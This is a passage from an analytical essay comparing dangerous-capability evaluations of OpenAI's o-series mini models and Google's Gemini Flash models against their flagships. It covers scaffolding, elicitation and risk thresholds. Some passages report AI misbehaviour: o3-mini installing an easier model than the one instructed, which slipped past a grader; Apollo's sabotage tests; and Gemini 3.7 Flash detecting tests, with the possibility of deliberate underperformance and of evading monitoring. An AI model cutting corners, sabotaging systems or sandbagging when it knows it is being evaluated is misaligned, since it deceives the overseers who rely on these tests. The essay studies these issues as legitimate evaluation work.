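OpenAI could release a model if its risk was Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The new rating therefore didn't block o3-mini's release, and o1 was already rated Medium for CBRN and persuasion. Only High and Critical counted as capability thresholds, so o3-mini overtook o1 without crossing one. The rating still had some effect, as OpenAI's new precautions for o3-mini included work on how a model might copy itself out of the company's control or improve itself.

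OpenAI has since replaced this scale. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed Low and Medium, because OpenAI said they had played no operational part in its work, and stopped tracking persuasion. It also divided model autonomy into AI self-improvement, which kept its own thresholds, and long-range autonomy and self-replication, which became research topics without thresholds. OpenAI released the larger o3 under the new scale and found it below High in every category, which cannot be compared directly with o3-mini's Medium. Constantin (2026) reported a further revision in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but High and Critical were still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating.

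### One benchmark, two scaffolds

OpenAI based o3-mini's Medium rating mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs. In each task, the model gets the code of an open-source program and a description of a real bug, and its fix has to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks.

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its steps. OpenAI used two:

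| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, non-final checkpoint | OpenAI's internal tools | 61 |
| o1 | Agentless | 48 |
| o3-mini, as launched | Agentless | 39 |

Agentless is a simpler, open-source scaffold that gives the model five tries to write a repair. OpenAI had chosen it for o1 because o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. The internal scaffold lets a model edit files and debug its work over many rounds.

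With Agentless, o1 solved about 43 more tasks than o3-mini. With the internal tools, o3-mini solved about 105 more tasks than it had with Agentless, which put it 13 points above o1. Its rank therefore depended on the scaffold, and o1 has no reported score with the internal tools. *OpenAI o3-mini*, OpenAI's (2025) launch announcement, described the internal scaffold as "maximum capability elicitation", so the comparison uses the best available scaffold for o3-mini but a substitute for o1. The 61% also came from a checkpoint that differed slightly from the launch candidate, so the released o3-mini could have scored a little higher or lower.

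Results also varied with the same scaffold. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gives o1 40.9% with Agentless, 7 points less than the figure OpenAI published eight weeks later. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the earlier figure came from a near-final checkpoint of o1, which may account for some of it. o3-mini with Agentless scored just 2 points below that earlier figure. A chart in the launch announcement gives o3-mini 48.9%, and a later OpenAI chart gives it 49.3%. o3-mini was clearly behind o1, level with it or far ahead, depending on which published figures a reader compares.

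The 61% score must have decided the rating, because o1 scored higher than o3-mini with Agentless and still kept the lower rating. It is debatable whether OpenAI's internal tools count as the "basic scaffolding" in the definition of Medium. OpenAI was right to use the better tools for a safety test, since an attacker would also look for good tools, but the test is weaker because OpenAI didn't give o1 the same tools.

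A model can lose many points because a test doesn't offer the tools it learned to use. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) tries to reproduce OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. OpenAI had not disclosed the tools used to get those scores, but Mavrin worked out what they were because the model kept calling the tools from its training even when none were described to it. With a scaffold built around those tools and the model's own message format, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%.

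METR had no such information when it tested an early checkpoint of o1 on a varied set of computer tasks. According to the o1 card, o1 with a simple scaffold seemed weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on those tasks. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for example by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 beat the score Claude had reached with the simple scaffold and matched people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. o1's Low rating may therefore have understated what it could do.

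### The rest of the autonomy evidence

o3-mini's other autonomy results were uneven. On coding questions from OpenAI's own job interviews, it scored 92%, better than the o1 models. On MLE-bench, which consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, it trailed o1-preview, an early version of o1. Given ten attempts, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions, more than 10 points above o3-mini. The finished o1 managed only 24%, so o3-mini's deficit here doesn't show that it was weaker than o1.

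o3-mini also had the highest success rate on several practical computer tasks, although o1-preview did best overall. An automatic grader occasionally passed o3-mini on some of the longer tasks, but OpenAI's staff read through those attempts and found major parts missing. In several, o3-mini had installed an easier model than the one the instructions named.

o3-mini scored 0%, the lowest of any model tested, on a test in which models try to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers. OpenAI suspects that confusion about tools caused much of the trouble, since o3-mini kept trying to use a command-line tool that the test didn't provide, even after repeated corrections. Mavrin's experiment suggests that o3-mini may have kept trying because it had learned to use such a tool in training.

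OpenAI ruled out a High rating because o3-mini did poorly on realistic research work, so this zero matters. A failure caused by calling the wrong tool reveals little about research ability, so the test cannot show how far o3-mini was below High. The MLE-bench result is better evidence for ruling out High, but OpenAI treats all these scores as lower bounds.

### Testing versions without safety training

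OpenAI ran many of its tests on both the release version of o3-mini and an unreleased version it calls "pre-mitigation". The pre-mitigation version had no safety training and had extra training to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe. The 2023 framework called for such versions so that testers could see the "worst known case" and judge how much protection the model needed.

The released o3-mini reliably refused OpenAI's long questions about biological threats, so the questions couldn't be used to measure what it knew. In another test, models had to place a laboratory order on a website. The version of o3-mini without safety training succeeded 92% of the time with an outside company's browser scaffold, but never with the other scaffold. The released version never succeeded with either. A tester who had used only the released version, or only the other scaffold, would have concluded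 that o3-mini couldn't do the task.

Removing safety training doesn't raise every score. When o3-mini had to find errors in laboratory procedures, it scored 18% without safety training and 23% with it. The two versions had different final training, and either can score higher on a given test. OpenAI gave both the same risk ratings, to be cautious.

### Strengths and weaknesses outside programming

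In biology, o3-mini did better than o1 on some tests and worse on others. OpenAI asked 46 experts to compare models' answers with those of human experts. The version of o1 without safety training won 75% of these comparisons on accuracy, 69% on clarity and 80% on practicality. The version of o3-mini without safety training did better on all three. o3-mini also matched the expert average of 38.4% on BioLP-bench, where o1 scored 33–34% according to the o1 card.

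On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, however, o3-mini scored 53% and o1 scored 59%, both above the human average. The questions combine text and images, and o3-mini did not support vision, according to the launch announcement. Some of the 6-point gap may therefore come from o3-mini's inability to see the images rather than from weaker knowledge of virology.

o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1 on 87 questions requiring expert radiological and nuclear knowledge, where o1 had scored 70%. On a broader set of nuclear questions, the two were roughly level. But specialists who talked freely with the versions without safety training rated 54 of 123 conversations with o3-mini as Medium risk (44%), compared with 10 of 42 for o1 (24%). The specialists differed between the two studies and chose their own questions, so this is only a loose comparison. It does suggest that a lower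 score on a knowledge quiz need not make a model less helpful in conversation.

The version of o3-mini without safety training scored highest in two games that test whether a model can manipulate GPT-4o. It persuaded GPT-4o to make a payment in 79% of conversations, compared with at most 27% for o1. In the other game, it got GPT-4o to say a secret word without becoming suspicious 73% of the time. It did worse at writing political messages. People preferred o1's messages to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's to o3-mini's.

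These leads may exist partly because o3-mini was more willing to comply with requests. The o1 card describes the unreleased version of o1 only as lacking safety training and doesn't mention extra training to be helpful. If OpenAI introduced that extra training with o3-mini, the small model may have been more willing to play a con artist or answer a sensitive question fully. But the o3-mini card may just describe the same procedure in more detail.

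OpenAI tested hacking with more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. The models had twelve attempts at each, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The table gives the share of challenges solved, in per cent:

| Level | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 50 | 46 | 61 |
| College | 25 | 13 | 21 |
| Professional | 16 | 13 | 21 |

The scores for the two older models come from the o1 card, and OpenAI updated fewer than 10% of the challenges before it tested o3-mini, to fix bugs and startup problems. These repairs are unlikely to explain an 8-point lead, because o3-mini would have had to solve nearly all the repaired challenges and o1 nearly none. The samples are small, though. If the challenges were spread evenly over the three levels, 8 points would be only about three challenges.

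o1's low scores may also say little about its hacking skill. It did worse than its own preview version, and OpenAI attributed that gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. At college level, o1-preview even outscored o3-mini. OpenAI rated all three models Low for cybersecurity, so o3-mini's lead over o1 did not change its rating.

### Greater ability or better elicitation

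o3-mini may have received a higher autonomy rating than o1 because it was more capable at the tasks that determined the rating, or because OpenAI drew out more of what it could do.

The best evidence for o3-mini's greater ability comes from tests that need little or no scaffolding. According to the launch announcement, o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting matched o1 in competition programming, and on another set of coding problems it beat o1 running at o1's highest setting. OpenAI had optimised o3-mini for science, mathematics and coding, but still described o1 as its broader model for general knowledge. A small model with that training could well be better than o1 at programming but know fewer specialised nuclear facts.

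o1 scored higher than o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified when both models used the same scaffold, which is evidence for better elicitation. To reach 61%, o1 would have needed to gain 13 points from the internal tools, a little over half of what o3-mini gained. METR's experience suggests that o1 could improve considerably with a better scaffold. However, unlike o3-mini, o1 was not built to work with tools, so it might have gained much less.

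The two explanations overlap, because using tools well is itself an ability that matters for autonomy. o3-mini was probably a slightly better programmer than o1 and a much better user of tools. The published scores can't show that it would have beaten o1 if OpenAI had put as much work into eliciting o1's abilities.

Both explanations are reasons to test the small model. If o3-mini was more capable, o1's Low rating did not apply to it, and a developer relying on that rating would have missed the first Medium rating. If o3-mini's capabilities were only better elicited, o1's rating was probably too low, and so a poor basis for clearing any other model. Testing o3-mini with better tools gave OpenAI a reason to doubt the older result.

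Skipping the tests would have done little harm here, since OpenAI could release a Medium model anyway. The same mistake near the High threshold would be much more serious. Changing the scaffold moved o3-mini's score by 22 points, more than any margin in the earlier invented examples.

A quick comparison of the two models might have missed o3-mini's higher risk level. With Agentless, o3-mini scored 9 points below o1, so it would have looked weaker to a developer using that test as a light-weight benchmark under the European Code. The Code's separate condition on tool access should have prevented lighter treatment, because o3-mini supported tools that o1 did not.

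OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves a similar gap for distilled models. It covers them if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model distilled from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. But o3-mini's increase on SWE-bench Verified appeared only with the better scaffold. The framework calls for testing with the best available scaffolds and with versions that rarely refuse, though only for models that OpenAI has already decided to cover.

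## o1-mini and o4-mini beside their larger siblings

OpenAI released o3-mini after o1, so newer training methods could explain its lead. It released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview in September 2024, and o4-mini on the same day as o3 in April 2025. These pairs allow fairer but still imperfect comparisons, because o1-preview was an early version of o1, and o4-mini's name suggests that it belongs to a later generation than o3. OpenAI doesn't say that either small model learned from its larger sibling.

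Current models are far more capable than either pair, so the pairs' scores are useful only for comparing each small model with its larger sibling.

### o1-mini and o1-preview

OpenAI built o1-mini for a narrower purpose than o1-preview. OpenAI (2024) said in its launch announcement, *OpenAI o1-mini*, that it had optimised the model for science, engineering and mathematics during pretraining, when a model first learns from vast amounts of text. o1-mini then went through the same reinforcement learning as o1.

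o1-mini cost 80% less to use than o1-preview and was better at mathematics and contest programming. It scored 70.0% on the AIME competition to o1-preview's 44.6%, and its rating on the Codeforces contest site was 1650 to o1-preview's 1258. But the finished o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, was slightly ahead of o1-mini on both (74.4% and 1673). o1-mini had overtaken the largest reasoning model on sale, but not the best one OpenAI had.

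The safety tests gave a different picture, and the result depended on which version of o1-preview OpenAI tested. In the system card for the pair, OpenAI reported most results for a near-final version and added some for the final one. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | o1-mini | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, high school | 28.7 | 26.7 | 43.0 |
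| Capture-the-flag, college | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capture-the-flag, professional | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.8 | 28.4 | 41.4 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab procedures) | 67.6 | 73.1 | 81 |

o1-mini beat the near-final version on three of the five tests and the final version on none. The near-final version may have had the skill without showing it, since an o1-preview without safety training did about as well as the final version on the hacking challenges. These hacking scores are not comparable with the higher ones that OpenAI later published for o1-preview alongside o1.

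Some of these differences could be chance. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

and a gap of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence. The formula treats the two results as independent. Both models faced the same questions, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller.

On the 477 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, o1-mini leads the near-final version by 2.5 standard errors and trails the final one by 1.8. On the 108 ProtocolQA questions, the final version leads by 2.3 standard errors. For the hacking challenges, the 14-point gap at the high-school level would need about 90 challenges at that level to reach two standard errors, and the gap at the professional level would need more than 350. OpenAI used just over a hundred across all three levels, so the hacking scores don't reliably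 separate the two models.

Other biology results were mixed. In versions without safety training, o1-preview's answers beat human experts' answers on accuracy in 72% of comparisons, and o1-mini's did in 67%. o1-preview also led on clarity, by 70% to 51%, but o1-mini led on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory, by 80% to 74%. Forty-four biology experts made all the judgements, so the 5- and 6-point gaps are less certain than one might expect from the large number of comparisons.

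On 33 questions about cloning DNA, the released version of o1-mini got one more right than near-final o1-preview. Both scored 66.7% on questions about tacit knowledge, meaning details that only specialists or people who have tried an experiment would know. GPT-4o, an older model without the same training in reasoning, also did, so this test barely distinguished between models.

With one browser scaffold, o1-mini succeeded in all ten attempts to order DNA from a website, and o1-preview succeeded in only one. With a different scaffold, o1-preview always downloaded a virus's published genome and o1-mini never did.

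OpenAI rated both o1-preview and o1-mini Medium for CBRN weapons and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, so a developer that had applied o1-preview's ratings to o1-mini would have been right.

### o4-mini and o3

In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) called the smaller model the best it had benchmarked on the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. When the models could run Python code, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 papers and o3 98.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the scores without tools, along with results on other public benchmarks. The cyber and AI research results come from the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, in which OpenAI (2025) placed both models below the High threshold in every category. Scores are in per cent except where the table gives a count:

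| Test | o4-mini | o3 | o4-mini's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 92.7 | 88.9 | Leads |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics competition) | 85.0 | 81.7 | Leads |
| PaperBench (reproducing AI research papers) | 24 | 18 | Leads |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), with Python | 15.4 | 15.8 | Ties |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.1 | 69.1 | Ties |
| Pattern Labs hacking challenges solved, out of 36 | 23 | 23 | Ties |
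| Reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes | 39 | 44 | Trails |
| Capture-the-flag, professional | 41 | 59 | Trails |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 14.7 | 20.2 | Trails |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 49 | Trails |

o4-mini's leads in mathematics are small. The two AIME papers for a year contain 30 problems between them, so 3.8 points is about one problem. The safer conclusion is that o4-mini was at least level with o3 in mathematics. The gap on SimpleQA is far too large to be chance: 29 points on about 4,000 questions is nearly 30 standard errors.

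o3 was probably stronger than o4-mini in cyber overall. It also led on the high-school challenges (89% to 80%) and the college ones (68% to 55%). If a hundred challenges were split evenly across the three levels, its average lead would be 13 points, or about two standard errors.

Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found a smaller gap between o3 and o4-mini. Of the firm's 19 easy challenges, o3 solved 16 and o4-mini solved 14. Of the 13 medium ones, o4-mini solved 9 and o3 solved 7. Neither solved any of the four hard ones. o4-mini succeeded more often at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (34% to 29%), the two tied at evading detection, and o3 was slightly ahead in simulated network attacks. Neither model could complete OpenAI's own simulated attacks on a network unless given part of the solution as code.

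The AI research results are also mixed. o4-mini scored higher than o3 on PaperBench, but this lead is hard to interpret because the older o1 also beat o3, with 23%. METR estimated that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, compared with 75 minutes for o4-mini. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed both models to sabotage other AI systems. o3 averaged 0.58 and o4-mini 0.17, though some of these scores come from a single attempt.

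In biology, o3 and o4-mini both beat the average human score of 40% on questions about virology experiments. With safety training removed, both also gave useful answers on all five stages of creating a biological threat. o3 did better than o4-mini on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Only the version of o3 with web browsing and no safety training beat the median expert's 42% on that test.

### Stored facts and reasoning

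Both small models came closest to their larger siblings, or beat them, on problems that can be solved by reasoning, but fell furthest behind on questions about rare facts. On SimpleQA, o1-mini scored 7% and o1-preview 42%, an even wider ratio than between o4-mini and its sibling. o3-mini was similarly strong in programming but weaker on specialised nuclear questions.

A competition problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, so a small model can make up for its size by writing out more steps, checking them and trying another approach. But reasoning can't produce an obscure person's date of birth if the model hasn't stored it in its parameters. o1-mini beat the larger GPT-4o by 90% to 60% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but scored 7% to GPT-4o's 38% on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. GPT-4o mini, an ordinary small model, scored 9% on SimpleQA.

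o1-mini seems to have declined about a third of the questions, but caution doesn't explain its low score, because it was right on only about one in ten of the questions it answered.

Research on storage suggests why size matters so much for facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country, and measured how much information the models retained. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter:

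bits of knowledge stored ≈ 2 × number of parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits. Later work summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) put the figure at about 3.6 bits per parameter and found that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. By either estimate, a sibling a tenth the size of its flagship can hold about a tenth as much. The facts it lacks will mostly be rare ones, since training text repeats common facts many times. Size and factual recall are linked closely enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses recall to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

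But this limit applies to a model's total knowledge, not to its knowledge of any one subject. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. In practice, training fills this capacity slowly. By one estimate in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Even so, the specialist knowledge in one dangerous field is a tiny part of what a model could learn. A small model trained heavily on virology could probably store more virology knowledge than a general-purpose flagship.

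### Where the pattern is weaker

In the one direct comparison in the o3 and o4-mini system card, web search widened the gap between the models. On questions about tacit biological knowledge, browsing raised o3's score by 7% but didn't raise o4-mini's. Much of this knowledge isn't online, and a model may need to know a field well to search it effectively. Web search can supply facts that a small model hasn't stored, so o4-mini might have gained more on questions with answers that are easy to look up.

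Biology questions also rarely test recall alone. Finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure requires knowing the normal procedure and reasoning about what would go wrong if it weren't followed. That may be why o1-mini trailed by much less on ProtocolQA than on SimpleQA. Its lead on ease of execution suggests that a model that knows fewer facts can still write instructions that are easier to follow, which could matter more to a novice.

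Small models have weaknesses besides missing facts. On Aider polyglot, a code-editing test whose exercises don't depend on rare facts, o4-mini scored 58.2% and o3 scored 79.6%. The test requires edits in an exact format, and OpenAI notes that smaller models are usually worse at following instructions. Better elicitation can remove some of this deficit. OpenAI at first attributed o4-mini's poor results in choosing between proposed bug fixes largely to misdiagnosed bugs, but said in a revised version of the card that o4-mini had not kept to the submission format and might do better with further elicitation.

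GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, released together in August 2025, fit only part of the pattern. GPT-5 mini trailed on all five mathematics and science tests OpenAI reported, so it did not repeat o4-mini's lead in mathematics. But it stayed close on AIME 2025 (91.1% against 94.6%) and fell much further behind on Humanity's Last Exam (16.7% against 24.8%), which draws on more specialised knowledge.

### Consequences for cyber and biology

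If the pattern holds more widely, a flagship's cyber results are a poor upper limit for its siblings. Finding a flaw in code depends largely on reasoning, and the limit on how much a small model can store is no reason to expect it to reason worse. o4-mini's slight lead in vulnerability discovery fits this, although o3's lead on the capture-the-flag challenges shows that hacking also requires other abilities. Some of these may depend on knowledge of particular tools and old software, which a real attacker could look up but the models could not, because OpenAI tested them without web access.

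The idea that a teacher's capabilities limit its student's is more plausible in biology, where a general-purpose flagship should know more rare facts than a smaller general-purpose model. It is least reliable when the small model has specialised training or good search tools, and on tasks such as planning an experiment or placing an order, where o1-mini sometimes did better than o1-preview.

Two pairs of models from one company cannot establish a general pattern, since the models' strengths may reflect OpenAI's training choices more than anything general about small models. In both pairs, the small model's risk ratings were no higher than its larger sibling's, so the threshold claim held, but OpenAI knew this only because it had tested all four models.

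## Gemini Flash: from relying on Pro's tests to separate tests

OpenAI tested o1-mini and o4-mini before rating them no riskier than their larger counterparts. In December 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two main tiers in its Gemini 3 family, without publishing comparable tests. It relied instead on dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship. In May 2026 it relied on Pro's tests again for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but added cyber tests. In August it gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a full assessment of its own.

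### Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment. Google found that Pro reached none of the framework's capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

Flash followed a month later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) justifies the release in one short paragraph. Google called Flash "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro" and concluded from Pro's results that Flash was unlikely to reach any critical capability level. The card includes new tests of Flash for ordinary content safety, such as how often it refuses harmless requests, but no cyber, CBRN or AI research results for Flash itself.

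In its launch announcement, Google's *Gemini 3 Flash*, the company reported that Flash had outscored Pro on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*, described this as outperforming Pro's "agentic coding skill" at less than a quarter of the cost. These are the two models' published scores, in per cent:

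| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 33.6 | 31.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 33.7 | 37.5 |

Flash leads Pro by nine tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, or about 0.7 standard errors by the formula used for OpenAI's pairs. Pro leads by three questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. Only Pro's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly three standard errors on 2,500 questions, is too large to attribute to chance. Describing Flash as "less capable" overall was therefore defensible.

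But that is only the average claim, and Google used it to support the threshold claim. The card gives no evidence on whether Flash was better or worse than Pro at hacking.

### Why Flash caught up

It isn't clear that Flash was distilled from Pro. The card describes Flash as "based on" Pro and built off Pro's "reasoning foundation", but never mentions distillation. Google also uses "based on" for successive versions of the same tier: its later cards describe 3.5 Flash as based on 3 Flash, and 3.7 Flash as based on 3.6 Flash. Still, distillation is likely here, because Google had said that it distilled the Flash models of the 1.5 and 2.5 generations. In *What (I think) makes Gemini 3 Flash so good and fast*, bdtechtalks noted how little Google had revealed about the new model and resorted to speculation.

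Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, discussed why Flash did so well on the technology talk show TBPN on launch day. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), Flash had received about a month's worth of improvements in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, that were not yet in Pro at its release. The summary attributes Flash's lead on ARC-AGI-2 to this timing rather than to a better architecture.

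This is a second-hand account of a remark by someone whose job is developer products, not model training. The later scores fit it well, though. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks through a command line, Google published these results:

| Model | Model card | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 70.3 |
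| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 85.8 |

The score rises with every release, whichever tier the model belongs to. The release date predicts the order better than the tier does.

Late post-training weakens the case for relying on a flagship's tests, for a reason unrelated to distillation. Google's results for Pro show what its training methods could produce in November 2025, but Flash was trained with the methods of December. According to the summary, Google's researchers could apply the new work to Flash because it was smaller. If that is usual, the newest methods will tend to reach the public first in a small model, while the newest full set of safety tests covers an older, larger one. The gap between the two models was one month for 3 Flash and three months for 3.5 Flash.

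### Gemini 3.5 Flash and the alert threshold

By May 2026 Google could no longer call its new Flash model less capable without qualification. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) includes these comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in per cent except for GDPval-AA:

| Test | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.1 | 54.2 |
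| MCP Atlas (multi-step tool use) | 83.6 | 78.2 |
| Finance Agent v2 | 57.9 | 43.0 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | 1656 | 1314 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.1 | 77.1 |
| Long documents (128,000 tokens) | 77.3 | 84.9 |

Flash led Pro on ten of the thirteen measures for which the card gives both scores. Some of the leads are small, but on professional work Flash led by 342 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer its work about 88% of the time. Pro kept its lead on expert questions, much as o3 did over o4-mini.

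Google still described 3.1 Pro as its "most generally capable model" and relied on its results, but its justification had changed. Google acknowledged that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" and said its assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities, and no material increase in performance, in the areas its framework covers. This is close to the domain claim, and it is the right comparison. But the card gives no scores to support it, so although readers can check Flash's lead in financial analysis, they can't check Google's claim that it has no such lead in biology.

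Google made an exception for cyber because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, which is set below the critical capability level and signals that a model may be near it. Google ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash itself and found that the model was below the critical level.

This follows from the logic of margin. Let c be the flagship's capability in one domain, d the sibling's lead over it, A the alert threshold and T the capability threshold. The sibling is safely below the threshold if

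c + d < T

If the flagship is below the alert threshold (c < A), the sibling can lead it by up to T − A and still be below T. Once the flagship has passed the alert threshold, its margin could be anything from T − A down to almost nothing, so knowing that it has not reached T no longer shows how large a lead the sibling can safely have.

Suppose the alert threshold is 50, the capability threshold is 60, and the sibling scores 8 points higher than the flagship. If the flagship scores 45, the sibling scores 53, which is below the capability threshold, so relying on the flagship's result is safe. If the flagship scores 55, the sibling scores 63 and crosses the capability threshold. Testing the sibling directly measures c + d, so neither part has to be guessed.

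Google did not apply this reasoning consistently. ConductAtlas, which tracks the wording of company documents, records in *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* that Google said 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold, as 3 Pro had before it. The condition that led to extra tests in May was therefore already met in December, when Google reported no extra tests for 3 Flash.

Google made the same argument in July for a still cheaper model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) repeats the May text almost word for word but leaves out the passage on additional cyber tests. Flash-Lite matched 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, at 54.2%, but scored 54.0% on Terminal-Bench, 16 points below 3.1 Pro and 22 below 3.5 Flash, which Google had by then tested separately. Flash-Lite seems unlikely to exceed both models in cyber capability, so the omission is easier to defend than the one in December.

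### Gemini 3.7 Flash's own assessment

In August 2026 Google stopped using a Pro model as a substitute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a verdict for each domain:

| Domain | Alert threshold | Critical capability level | Google's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Reached | Not reached | Modest improvement on what testers could do with the web |
| Cyberattack | Reached | Not reached | Only the verdict |
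| Harmful manipulation | Not reached | Not reached | Some influence on people's beliefs and behaviour in conversation |
| AI research | Not reached | Not reached | Completes single coding tasks but cannot link them into a research project unaided |

The CBRN verdict is the closest of those explained in the card. Some experts got accurate, usable information from the model on every step of both scenarios they tested, so Google judged that it had reached the alert threshold. Google placed it below the critical level because its average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. This is a reasonable basis for the verdict, since a novice would find such steering much harder, but it makes the verdict depend on how much expertise Google expects an attacker to have.

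The May card had mentioned an alert only in cyber, so a Flash model seems to have reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons when the last Pro model with a published card had not. The comparison is loose because Google could have changed its tests in the meantime. Flash's scores on ordinary benchmarks also rose. On LABBench2, a set of realistic biology research tasks, it went from 76.1% in version 3.6 to 82.1% in version 3.7.

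Google also assessed 3.7 Flash against "tracked capability levels", which version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added in some domains. One covers stealth (the ability to evade monitoring) and situational awareness (a model's ability to understand its own circumstances). 3.7 Flash was about level with 3.1 Pro on stealth and stronger on situational awareness. It could detect when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions, and Google concluded that it had not reached the tracked level.

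That is a published case of a Flash model beating the reference flagship in an area the framework covers. It also matters for the other results, because a model that recognises tests can more easily underperform in them on purpose. Google does not report any sign that 3.7 Flash did so.

Google doesn't explain why it changed its approach, but it probably no longer had a suitable flagship to rely on. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* said in July that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing with partners. The latest Pro model with a model card was 3.1 Pro, which by August was six months old and well behind on many tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports that 3.6 Flash scored 54.0% on a test with million-token documents, where 3.1 Pro scored 26.3%.

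Flash was also improving quickly in a risk domain. On MLE-bench, the set of machine-learning competitions that OpenAI used for o3-mini, Google reported 49.7% for 3.5 Flash and, two months later, 63.9% for 3.6 Flash. Changes of that size would have made it hard to keep claiming "no material increase" over a February model.

The separate assessment also gave outsiders more to examine, because Google produced a full framework report for the 3.7 generation. In July, Google DeepMind's framework page still listed only one full report, on Gemini 3 Pro. So the two 3.5 models had relied on 3.1 Pro's results, which Google had published only in summary.

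### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Between those two assessments, Google fine-tuned 3.5 Flash for cybersecurity, one of the risk domains. The resulting model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, is trained to find and fix security vulnerabilities. Several copies of it run inside CodeMender, Google's code security agent, where they examine software and combine their findings into one report. Google says this system is competitive with the frontier on CyberGym, a benchmark built from vulnerabilities in real software.

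The whole system produced this result, and its several agents and purpose-built scaffold may account for much of it, as OpenAI's internal tools did for o3-mini's score on software repair. But Google chose the small model because it was cheap enough to run in large numbers, and called its combination of performance and efficiency an "ideal foundation" for this work. If each attempt at finding a flaw costs a quarter as much, an attacker with a fixed budget can make four times as many attempts. A test that compares models attempt by attempt doesn't measure this advantage.

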